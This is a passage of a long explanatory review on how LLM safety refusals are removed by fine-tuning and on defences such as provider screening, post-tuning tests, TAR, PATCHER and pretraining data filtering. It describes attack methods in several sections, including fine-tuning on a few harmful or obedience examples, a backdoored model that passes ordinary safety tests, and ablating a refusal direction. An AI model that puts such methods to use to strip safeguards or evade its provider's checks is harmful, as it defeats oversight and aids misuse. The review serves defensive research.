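Neither account explains where the harmful answers come from. The model must already have the material, because ten examples are far too few to teach it about fraud, malware and the other subjects in the tests. The base models that answered most of the harmful requests had received neither safety training nor harmful examples. Suppressing a direction also gives a model no new information, yet the models that Arditi and colleagues altered this way still produced harmful answers. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) got harmful answers from models specially trained to resist fine-tuning, without fine-tuning them. They concluded that such safeguards leave the knowledge from pretraining in place.

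This explains why removing refusals takes so little training, since changing which reply is likely takes much less than teaching a subject. It also explains why a tampered model can remain capable. It doesn't explain why refusals are fragile, because a model could in principle have dangerous knowledge and still have refusals that are hard to remove. Fine-tuning on a few examples can't uncover knowledge that the model never had, and a convincing answer to a test request doesn't show that a model has the expert knowledge needed for the most difficult crimes.

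### Ordinary forgetting

A neural network trained on a new task often loses the ability to do an old one, because training adjusts weights that both tasks use. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It could explain why fine-tuning accidentally removes refusals, but if it were the full explanation, refusals should fade at about the same pace as other abilities.

While fine-tuning two models on harmless data, Guo and colleagues used harmful requests to test the models' refusals and MMLU to test their general knowledge.

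| | Before | 100 harmless examples | 5,000 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsafe answers | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU score | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, unsafe answers | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU score | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |

Refusals collapsed after 100 examples and then got no worse, while general knowledge kept falling. The researchers therefore attribute the damage at 5,000 examples to forgetting, but not the early collapse. The Qwen model's results support this explanation well, because it lost most of its refusals while its MMLU score fell by less than five points. The Llama model's score had already fallen by almost 14 points after 100 examples, so forgetting may have contributed from the start.

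They also found that the loss was easy to reverse. Ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0% after the smaller fine-tuning run, and 50 were enough after the larger one. This suggests that the model had kept most of what it needed to refuse, although networks can often relearn a forgotten skill faster than they first learned it. In one Llama model with extra safety training, starting each reply with an apology cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% without further training. The researchers took this as a sign that the effects of safety training had survived inside the model. But in the 2024 experiment, an apology worked just as well on the base models, which had no safety training.

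Part of the accidental loss may come from the way fine-tuning begins. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, its harmfulness rate reached 22.1% after ten adjustments to the weights and only 25.5% after more than 600. They suspected that this was because the model usually opened helpful replies with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the training examples went straight to the answer. This mismatch made the first adjustments unusually large, which may have disturbed the openings of refusals as well. In a separate comparison, starting with smaller adjustments cut the final rate from 23.4% to 3.8%. It made no difference when the training examples were harmful, and the rate still reached 89.4%.

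### Base models as a test

If safety training built a lasting barrier, a finished chat model should be harder to turn to harmful use than the base model it came from. In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues compared eight such pairs. The finished models had received post-training, which covers instruction tuning, safety training and anything else that follows pretraining. For the seven Qwen and Llama pairs, the table gives each model's average StrongREJECT score after malicious tampering, as graded by a small model trained for the purpose. (The two versions in the eighth pair, from Mistral, already differed sharply before tampering.)

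| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Post-training made the Qwen models less harmful after tampering but made the Llama models more harmful. The effects were in the same directions under the general-purpose grader that Hossain and colleagues used for their main results, but the gaps were very modest for the two larger Llama models.

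The Llama result probably has little to do with safety. After malicious tampering, the base and post-trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter model each refused 10% of the harmful requests, but the post-trained version's answers were slightly more specific and convincing. At 1 billion parameters, the post-trained version refused less often than the base model (12% against 20%) and gave much more specific answers. In a small sample of replies that the researchers read, the Llama base models often continued the user's text instead of answering it. Instruction tuning had taught the post-trained models to answer directly, and they could still do so after the tampering.

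After tampering, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model still refused 15% of the requests, compared with 9% for its base model, and its harmful answers were slightly lower in quality. At 8 billion parameters, the refusal rates were almost equal, at 11% and 10%, and most of the remaining gap came from the quality of the answers.

The comparison fits the retained-knowledge account best. Each pair shares the same pretraining, and at 8 billion parameters the two versions ended up almost equally harmful. The accounts based on opening tokens and on a few directions also predict that tampering will remove nearly all refusals, but neither predicts opposite effects in the two families. Severe general forgetting cannot explain the main results, because Hossain and colleagues excluded any version that had lost more than 10% of its MMLU-Pro score. None of the accounts explains why the 4-billion-parameter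 Qwen model kept more refusals than the others. Hossain and colleagues say the details of Qwen's safety training are unknown, so nobody outside Alibaba can easily check whether it was deeper. The comparison is also a weak test of safety training in particular, because post-training changes many things at once.

### Whether deeper safety training would help

Deeper safety training should help if refusals depend on the opening tokens, and results from the deepened Llama model partly confirm this. If refusals depend on a few directions, spreading them across more of the network should also help, and Guo and colleagues recommend trying this. But Springer and colleagues think the fragility is intrinsic to how fine-tuning works and don't expect better training data to fix it.

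If the main problem is that the model retains harmful knowledge, deeper safety training can make refusals harder to remove, but it cannot limit what the model will provide once they are gone. Data filtering aims to do that by producing a model without the knowledge. If the main problem is that the model forgets its safety training, the depth of that training matters less than what happens during fine-tuning. Mixing in some examples of refusals, or starting with smaller adjustments, could protect an honest customer but would not stop an attacker.

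Giving a model more safety training does not necessarily make that training deeper. Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on either 256 or about 10,000 extra harmful requests paired with explicit refusals, then fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples from one of two collections. In all four comparisons, models given 256 extra examples lost more refusals than models given none. With 10,000 extra examples, fine-tuning on one collection left Llama giving unsafe answers to 59.6% of harmful requests, compared with 75.4% without the extra training, but Qwen's rate was higher with the extra training, at 67.5% compared with 63.6%. After fine-tuning on the other collection, both models did slightly better with the 10,000 examples than without them. All the extra examples taught the models to refuse from the first word, so they may have reinforced the same few opening tokens that fine-tuning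 changes most.

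## Fine-tuning through a company's own service

The provider of a fine-tuning API can screen the customer's data, add examples of refusals during training, test the finished model and monitor how people use it. *Antibody* (2026), which proposes a defence for such services, describes the provider's task as limiting the harm from a customer's data without making the model worse at the job the customer wants done. Most customers are presumably honest, so a provider would find it hard to keep a safeguard that made their models worse.

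### Screening the uploaded data

The provider sees every example before training starts, so it can easily reject an openly harmful dataset. Microsoft said in early 2025 that a job on its service failed if the data contained harmful content above a set severity. The customer wasn't charged and got a message naming the kinds of harm.

How much screening catches depends on the tool. In 2023, OpenAI's screening flagged none of the 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded. Three general moderation tools that the researchers tried flagged 4% to 17% of the harmful requests and 17% to 27% of the answers. GPT-4, working from the written policies and a grading scale, gave all 100 examples the worst grade, so OpenAI could have caught this dataset with a model it already had. But neither GPT-4 nor the other tools flagged the ten examples that trained the model to be more obedient. In *Fundamental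 Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025), research for the UK AI Security Institute, Davies, Winsor and colleagues found that looking for harmful examples one by one, in the training data or in later use, is a fundamentally limited defence.

Screening requires honest customers to let the provider inspect data that may be private or commercially valuable. It can also block harmless work. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer said their data was clean and asked why OpenAI had rejected it as an "unsafe training file". Another user complained that the same dataset was blocked a month later. Nobody outside OpenAI can check these accounts, and they don't show how common such errors are. Explaining each rejection, as Microsoft does in general terms, would help honest customers correct their data, but it would also show attackers what to change.

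### Adding safety examples during training

A provider can also mix its own examples of refusals into the customer's data, so that fine-tuning trains the model to keep refusing. Qi and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo with three of their datasets. The table gives the harmfulness rate after each run, with the number of added safety examples in brackets.

| Customer's data | Original model | No safety examples | Fewest | More | Most |
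|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 72.1% (10) | 26.4% (50) | 23.0% (100) |
| 10 obedience examples | 0% | 87.3% | 43.3% (3) | 40.0% (5) | 13.0% (10) |
| A harmless collection | 5.5% | 31.8% | 21.8% (250) | 19.7% (500) | 22.1% (1,000) |

Adding 100 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones cut the harmfulness rate, the share of harmful requests the model fully complied with, from 91.8% to 23.0%. The rate before fine-tuning was 1.8%. Most of the reduction came from the first 50 safety examples. On the harmless collection, increasing the number of safety examples from 250 to 1,000 made no clear difference, and the final rate was still four times the rate before fine-tuning.

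Qi and colleagues expected the gap because OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train the original model's refusals, while the added examples only showed the model what to say. Later results on accidental loss of safety training are more encouraging. Guo and colleagues restored two small models' refusals by adding ten safety examples after harmless fine-tuning rather than during it.

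A provider doesn't know how many of a customer's examples are harmful, so it can't match them one for one with safety examples, as the researchers did. It would have to add safety examples to every job, including those of honest customers, whose models might then refuse reasonable requests or do their intended task less well. Qi and colleagues left these possible side effects for later work. OpenAI leaves some of this work to customers. Its customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, refers customers whose tuned models fail its safety tests to the company's published rules for model behaviour for ideas about what training data to add.

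### Testing the tuned model

Testing a model after fine-tuning can catch harm that wasn't visible in the training data. OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, violence and advice on committing illicit acts. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft also tests each tuned model before making it available.

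These tests suit accidental loss particularly well, because an honest customer isn't hiding anything and a standard set of harmful requests should reveal a large change. OpenAI's guide doesn't give the pass marks, so it is unclear how small a change the company would notice. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own tests for their intended use.

An attacker can get a harmful model past a safety test that uses only ordinary requests by giving it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a signal the attacker knows. Qi and colleagues made a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a backdoor. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the ordinary test requests, close to the original model's 1.8%, but 63.3% when the backdoor was active.

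Checking both the training data and the model's behaviour catches more harmful fine-tuning jobs than checking either alone. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI system access to the training data and to the model before and after fine-tuning, and asked it to rate the risk of each job. It audited each of eight harmful and five harmless jobs 20 times. With all its tools, it caught the harmful jobs in 56.2% of audits, at a false positive rate of 1%. At the same false positive rate, it caught 23.1% when it could only read the data and 19.4% when it could only run a standard safety test.

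A 1% false positive rate could affect many honest customers. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 jobs and 100 of them are malicious. At these rates, the auditor would catch about 56 of the malicious jobs and wrongly flag about 1,000 honest ones, so roughly 95% of the flagged jobs would be honest. The 1% is also a rough estimate, because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless jobs. Some false alarms may be useful to honest customers, though, because they can reveal real weaknesses. Egler and colleagues attribute part of the error to weaknesses that harmless fine-tuning accidentally caused.

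Safety testing has disrupted some ordinary work. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a version of GPT-4.1 mini tuned to plan data analyses had failed the safety tests. A model retrained on an older dataset with the same settings also failed, although that dataset had previously produced a model that passed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to stop this from happening again, and that the customer might have to wait a day or two before retrying.

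### Monitoring its use

Once the tuned model is running, the provider can see the requests and answers and run a separate filter on both. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of controls on AI models in use, lists separate moderation filters, per-account usage limits, access controls and suspension as measures that someone who fine-tunes a model cannot change unless they also control the platform.

*Beyond Training* also argues that neither monitoring nor filtering alone is enough against someone who can fine-tune, and recommends verifying which model is running. This is easy for a provider that trained the tuned model and hosts it, because it can compare that model with the original at any time and test it again if a customer's requests look suspicious.

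Monitoring works best against misuse that takes time. A fraud operation that needs thousands of messages gives the provider many chances to notice a pattern and close the account. But a single dangerous answer can do harm before the provider reviews it and suspends the customer.

Honest customers give up some privacy here too, and they can lose access because of other people's behaviour. A company that resells access to a model may send requests from thousands of users through one account, and suspending that account would cut them all off. On November 11, 2026, Google made generally available a feature that lets these companies attach an anonymised label for each user to their Gemini requests, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google can then trace a violation to one person and is less likely to penalise the whole project. OpenAI's *Safety checks*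 describes a similar identifier, and OpenAI may restrict or block users whose biological or chemical activity looks risky.

### Which models customers can fine-tune

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared eight AI companies and listed three as offering fine-tuning for their closed models. Two of the three have since withdrawn models or begun closing the service.

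| | November 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, for active existing customers only |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon Bedrock | No new jobs on Claude 3 Haiku |
| Google | Five Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models, including 2.5 Pro | Newer Flash models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash |

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Since July 2, 2026, even existing customers have been able to start a job only if they had used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. OpenAI set October 23 as the shutdown date for GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and customers' versions of both. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* listed only o4-mini for that method, in which a grader written by the customer scores the model's answers and training favours the high-scoring ones. OpenAI will stop accepting new jobs on January 6, 2027, and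 will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their tuned versions, on January 14. Its published timetable gives no reason, so the closure is not evidence that OpenAI found the service too dangerous.

These dates apply to OpenAI's own platform. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI models separately, and in February 2026 it published a worked example of fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on its Foundry service.

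Claude 3 Haiku was already an old, small model when the Future of Life Institute made its comparison. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) called Bedrock the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude models. A July 2026 copy of AWS's list of models it could fine-tune still included Claude 3 Haiku, in one region. But according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, the model became "legacy" in that region on March 10, 2026, which stops new fine-tuning jobs, and AWS withdrew it there on September 10. Customers now appear unable to fine-tune any Claude model through a public service.

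AWS also withdrew four of the seven Llama models on the same list in July 2026 and moved the other three to legacy status on September 30. Amazon's own Nova text models remain.

Google is still adding models to its fine-tuning service, and made fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on November 20, 2026. A year earlier, customers could fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the Future of Life Institute treated as Google's leading model. Google didn't mention fine-tuning in its November 2026 announcements of the newer Gemini 4 models. The institute recorded that Google had safety mitigations in place. In its December 2025 tuning guide, Google Cloud described ways for customers to evaluate a tuned model, but no compulsory safety test like OpenAI's.

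### How close the risk comes to that of open weights

Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the team behind the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, argued that fine-tuning APIs bring the risk of closed models closer to that of open ones. It advised policymakers to focus on how people use models and on reducing risks, rather than on whether a model is open or closed.

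The experiments support this for refusals. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples removed more of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals than of Llama-2-7b-Chat's, although OpenAI controlled the training and Meta did not. If a regulator approved a closed model because of its refusals and then allowed anyone to fine-tune it, customers could end up using a model quite different from the one the regulator approved.

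Risk also depends on what someone can do with the model after removing its refusals. The owner of a modified Llama 2 can use it privately and indefinitely, whereas OpenAI could filter the answers of a modified GPT-3.5 Turbo or delete it. Qi and colleagues acknowledged that closed models allow more safeguards, but warned that many existing ones were imperfect. A fine-tuning API makes a closed model's refusals about as easy to remove as an open model's, but the total risk is lower if the provider uses the controls it still has. A provider that never looked at its customers' data or requests would lose most of that advantage.

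A closed model could still be more dangerous than an open-weight one if it were much more capable. This is unlikely to be a large concern for OpenAI's service at present, because GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and OpenAI recommends replacing it with a model from its GPT-6 family. Anyone intent on misuse could probably find an open-weight model that is at least as capable and use it without a company watching. The concern would return if a provider offered fine-tuning of its strongest model.

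Some services fine-tune models whose weights are already public. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) lists gpt-oss-120b and several Qwen models as ones customers can train on Amazon's machines. Amazon can refuse a harmful job, but the customer can download the same model and train it elsewhere, so checks on such a service mainly keep honest customers from accidentally removing the model's refusals.

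## Methods for making safeguards survive fine-tuning

A developer that publishes a model's weights lacks the controls of a fine-tuning service, so any protection against fine-tuning has to be in the weights before release. Researchers have tried two methods. One is to train the model so that its refusals, or its apparent ignorance of a dangerous subject, are hard to undo. The other is to keep dangerous text out of the training data, so that the model has little dangerous knowledge to reveal after fine-tuning removes its refusals.

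### Training against simulated attacks

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson and Mitchell, 2022), published before ChatGPT's release, proposed the first approach, "task blocking", which means training a model so that it is hard to adapt to harmful tasks but still works well on desirable ones. Henderson and Mitchell noted that the main tools against misuse at the time were restricted access and export controls, which limit who gets a model but not what they do with it. Their algorithm used meta-learning, a kind of training that judges a model by how it performs after further training. Researchers normally use meta-learning to help a model learn new tasks quickly, but Henderson and Mitchell used it to find weights from which a model learns harmful tasks badly.

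A 2025 method called SEAM is meant to make a model self-destruct, losing its general abilities if someone fine-tunes it to give harmful answers. As Kuo and colleagues describe it, SEAM compares two directions in which the weights could move, one that improves harmful answers and one that improves harmless answers, and trains the model until the two point in opposite directions.

The best-known method of this kind is Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, then train it to keep that safeguard under simulated fine-tuning attacks. They used TAR both to protect refusals and to protect "unlearning", which is training that suppresses a model's knowledge of a subject. Its objective has two parts:

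$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}(\mathrm{attack}(\theta);\,\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{TR}})\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta;\,\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{retain}})$$

Here θ is the model's weights, and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack drawn from a set 𝒜. The first part is the tamper-resistance loss, which is high when the attacked model still shows the unwanted knowledge or behaviour on a set of dangerous examples, D_TR. The 𝔼 denotes the average of this loss over the simulated attacks. The second part is a penalty for losing ordinary ability, measured by testing the model that the developer will release, without any attack, on harmless text, D_retain. The two λs set how much ability the developer will give up for resistance.

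The second penalty has two ingredients of its own:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta,x) + \lVert h_{\theta}(x)-h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^{2}\big]$$

L_LM is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly on a harmless text x. The other term grows as the model's activations h on that text become more different from those of θ₀, the model before this stage of training.

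Suppose a developer wants to suppress a model's knowledge of biological weapons. In each round, the training program draws a batch of text on that subject, picks an attack from its set and fine-tunes a copy of the current model for 64 steps, as an attacker would. It computes the tamper-resistance loss on the copy and calculates which change to the weights would reduce it. The program does the same for several attacks and averages the results. Next it draws some harmless text and calculates which change would reduce the retain loss on the original model. It adds the two changes, weighted by the λs, uses the sum to make one small adjustment to the original model and discards the copies. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 of these rounds to protect unlearning and 100 to protect refusals.

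TAR approximates each attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so it can take the change that would have improved the attacked copy and apply it directly to the original. An exact calculation would have to trace how every original weight affected every step of each attack, which may not be feasible for a large model.

The choice of tamper-resistance loss matters a great deal. Earlier work had tried to make the attacker's training loss as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried something similar, the model learned to raise this loss sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but the attack soon recovered. They had more success with a loss that rewards the attacked copy for spreading its predictions over many possible next tokens. Over the course of training, this came to hinder the simulated attack at every step. To protect refusals, they used a loss that favours a refusal over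 a harmful answer.

"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" reports tests of the unlearning version of TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The tests used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related expert knowledge that is not itself hazardous. Guessing would score 25%. The table gives the average accuracy over 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, for TAR and for RMU, an unlearning method with no protection against fine-tuning.

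| WMDP accuracy | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| RMU, before attack | 31.2% | 27.5% | 29.5% |
| RMU, after attack | 64.9% | 46.0% | 42.2% |
| TAR, before attack | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| TAR, after attack | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

Fine-tuning restored most of the knowledge that RMU had suppressed but very little of what TAR had suppressed. TAR also lowered the model's accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects by 10.6 percentage points on average. It was less consistent at resisting low-rank adaptation and other attacks that differed from those simulated during training.

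By its developers' own figures, TAR was promising for suppressing knowledge but poor at preserving refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on average against the model with TAR, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also cut the model's MT-Bench score for conversation from 8.1 to 6.3.

### Disrupting the model's activations

Two other methods from 2024 change the activations that a model computes when it processes harmful text. One of them, representation noising, pushes the activations for harmful questions and answers towards random noise at every layer, as described in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025). This is meant to remove the harmful information so that fine-tuning cannot recover it. The method's developers reported that a model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions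 after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

Circuit breaking trains small adapters at several layers to leave the activations for harmless text unchanged and make those for harmful text perpendicular to their original direction (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Ignorance*). If this works, later layers can no longer use the harmful content.

Neither circuit breakers nor representation noising protected refusals in Tamirisa and colleagues' comparison. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 84.8% of the time against a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers and 72.5% of the time against the same model without them. The rate for representation noising was 74.5%, but that was on an older Llama 2 model and is not directly comparable. Tamirisa and colleagues had developed a rival method, so their results also needed checking.

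### What outside tests found

Qi and colleagues retested representation noising with the published model, code, data and grader, but shuffled the order of the fine-tuning examples and ran each attack five times. The developers' original result fell within the range of these runs. In two of the three versions of the attack, however, the worst run left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one. An attacker could therefore break the defence by running the same attack a few more times.

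The same thing happened to TAR. Qi and colleagues repeated three of its developers' own attacks five times each, using different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), and some of the runs broke the defence. These attacks lasted 1,000 steps. TAR's developers had claimed resistance to as many as 5,000, but changed this to "hundreds" in a later version of their paper.

Other small changes mattered too, such as running the same attack with different software or changing the format of the test questions. Qi and colleagues concluded that developers should state exactly which attacks a defence withstands. They compared this with the rating of safes, where one certificate means only that a safe can resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

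Casper and colleagues found a similar gap across the field in March 2026. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers test the defences, the best ones last only several hundred training steps. Methods that last longer usually remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency. The comparison is a little rough because each step usually processes several examples, so a few hundred steps can cover several thousand examples. But both figures for TAR are in steps, so the gap there is real.

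Hossain and colleagues included five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *TamperBench*, which searches for the most damaging attack on each model. They used the weights that the defences' developers had published. TAR did best, lowering the worst-case StrongREJECT score from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight percentage points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

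The 0.12 improvement may therefore partly reflect the model's lost ability. *TamperBench* limits how much an attack can lower a model's MMLU-Pro score, but it measures the loss from the defended model's score before the attack. An attack on the TAR model could qualify if it left a score of about 0.16, whereas an attack on the undefended model had to leave about 0.41. A model with such a low score may give vaguer answers to harmful requests simply because it is less capable.

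Of the other four defences, only CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, made a noticeable difference. It cut the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, which could matter to a company that removes refusals by accident. After malicious attacks, the average score was 0.85, the same as with no defence.

Published weights might represent a method poorly, so Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, with the settings their developers recommended, to three models with about 8 billion parameters. Four of the seven, including CRL, left the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on Qwen3-8B. Two others nearly destroyed the Llama models' general ability, reducing their MMLU-Pro scores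 to between 0.07 and 0.09, and the models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness after the attacks.

Some defences helped against a much weaker attack, a short one that used only 2% harmful data. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences against it. One of them, Booster, reduced the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3 8B. A version of TAR reduced the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When they returned to the full-strength attack, every score was at least 0.82.

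An honest company could easily do something like the weak attack by accident, if it collected customer conversations for fine-tuning and missed a few harmful ones. A defence against this is worth having, provided it doesn't make the model much worse. The tuned version of Booster still lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 0.08, and many companies would probably choose a different model.

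### Attacks that skip fine-tuning

Defences such as TAR and SEAM are designed for attackers who fine-tune the model. In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues tested them against two simpler attacks. One removes the internal direction that controls refusal, and the other writes the first words of the model's reply.

Starting the reply had little effect on the larger models, but removing the direction worked well. On one benchmark, the share of harmful requests that succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 13% to 85% with no added defence, from 2% to 73% with SEAM, and from 5% to 26% with TAR. These are worst-case figures, because the researchers tried 96 variations of the attack and counted a request as successful if any worked. Ten variations chosen in advance still achieved 85% of the full success rate on average.

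TAR's apparently good result of 26% came with a large loss of ability. The model scored 47.4% on MMLU with TAR, 63.0% with SEAM and 68.0% with neither. On another benchmark, the TAR model complied with 29% of harmful requests before any attack, while the ordinary model complied with 7%. In a separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, removing the direction succeeded 83% of the time against TAR and 99% against the undefended model. How well TAR resists this attack evidently depends on how the developer applies TAR.

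Kuo and colleagues then built a defence that simulates the removal of the refusal direction during training. Adding it to TAR reduced the success rate of that attack from 83% to 67%, and that of fine-tuning from 50.4% to 43.0%. Both rates are still too high to reassure a developer whose model could help with a serious crime. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) also argues that testing resistance to fine-tuning doesn't fully measure tamper resistance, since people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations using far fewer resources.

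Casper and colleagues suggest that training against a wider variety of attacks might make models more generally resistant, because each existing method simulates only a narrow range of attacks. They also say there may be a fundamental limit to how deeply any training after pretraining can remove knowledge. Kuo and colleagues lean towards the second view and think robust safety will require eliminating the harmful knowledge.

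### Longer simulated attacks

Another possible reason for TAR's weakness is that its simulated attacks are too short. Training a model only against attacks of 64 steps may not protect it from one of 2,000. But TAR runs new attacks for every adjustment to the model, so making them much longer would take a huge amount of compute.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), published in June, proposes a cheaper way to use longer attacks. The method, called PATCHER, runs one long simulated attack, saves the total change it made to the weights, and reuses that change for as many as 1,000 adjustments. The training minimises

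$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(\theta+\delta) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

where L is the penalty for failing to give safe answers, θ is the current weights and δ is the saved change. The first term asks for safe answers after the attack, and the second asks for safe answers before it. In the main experiments α was 0.5, so the two counted equally. PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times with the attack and defence running in parallel on separate GPUs.

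The main tests used a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows the range of attack success rates across three sets of harmful requests, after fine-tuning on three datasets.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the simulated attacks | 38.8% to 58.6% | 18.1% to 26.5% |
| First unfamiliar collection | 29.8% to 70.4% | 18.8% to 47.8% |
| Second unfamiliar collection | 25.2% to 76.1% | 15.7% to 71.4% |

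PATCHER more than halved the success rate of attacks that resembled the simulated ones, but helped less against other attacks. The protection also weakened as the attacker used more data. Lengthening the simulated attacks from 50 to 300 steps made the defence much stronger, but the gains levelled off after that.

These are the developers' own results, and TAR's history is a good reason to wait for an independent test. The default attack also mixed each harmful example with four harmless ones, which makes it milder than the full-strength attacks in *TamperBench*. In the same tests, TAR did worse than ordinary safety training, with an attack success rate of 91.2% on one set of requests, compared with 56.0% for ordinary training. TAR had beaten ordinary refusal training in its own developers' tests, so the results of these comparisons seem to depend heavily on who runs them and how.

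### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

All of these methods start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered out text related to biological threats before pretraining several models, each with 6.9 billion parameters.

The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model compiled from about 24,000 scientific documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining data, go straight into the training set. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, can then examine the rest and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

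O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they used the classifier sparingly. For the main part of pretraining, they discarded every document that failed the first stage, 8.4% of the total. They used the classifier to keep harmless documents in only one version of the model, and only in the last phase of training. The filter must have removed plenty of ordinary biology, but they found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

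The researchers then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this better than models with circuit breakers in nearly every comparison, and the researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement over earlier defences. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. This is useful for companies that adapt open models to their own work, since they would have no safeguard to remove by accident.

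The 10,000-step figure also comes from the method's own developers, as TAR's 5,000 did. *TamperBench* doesn't provide an outside check, because Hossain and colleagues tested only defences based on refusals. There is better reason to believe this claim than TAR's, because fine-tuning can't uncover knowledge that a model never acquired, and O'Brien and colleagues have published their models so that others can attack them. But the models are small, had no instruction tuning and were not competitive with other models of their size. The researchers also measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which are easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original version of their biology test, so they removed items that models could answer from the answer choices alone.

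A filtered model can still use dangerous text included in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered these questions well. Adding circuit breakers stopped them from using the abstracts, but an attacker could undo this effect with fine-tuning, and no combination of defences withstood both attacks together.

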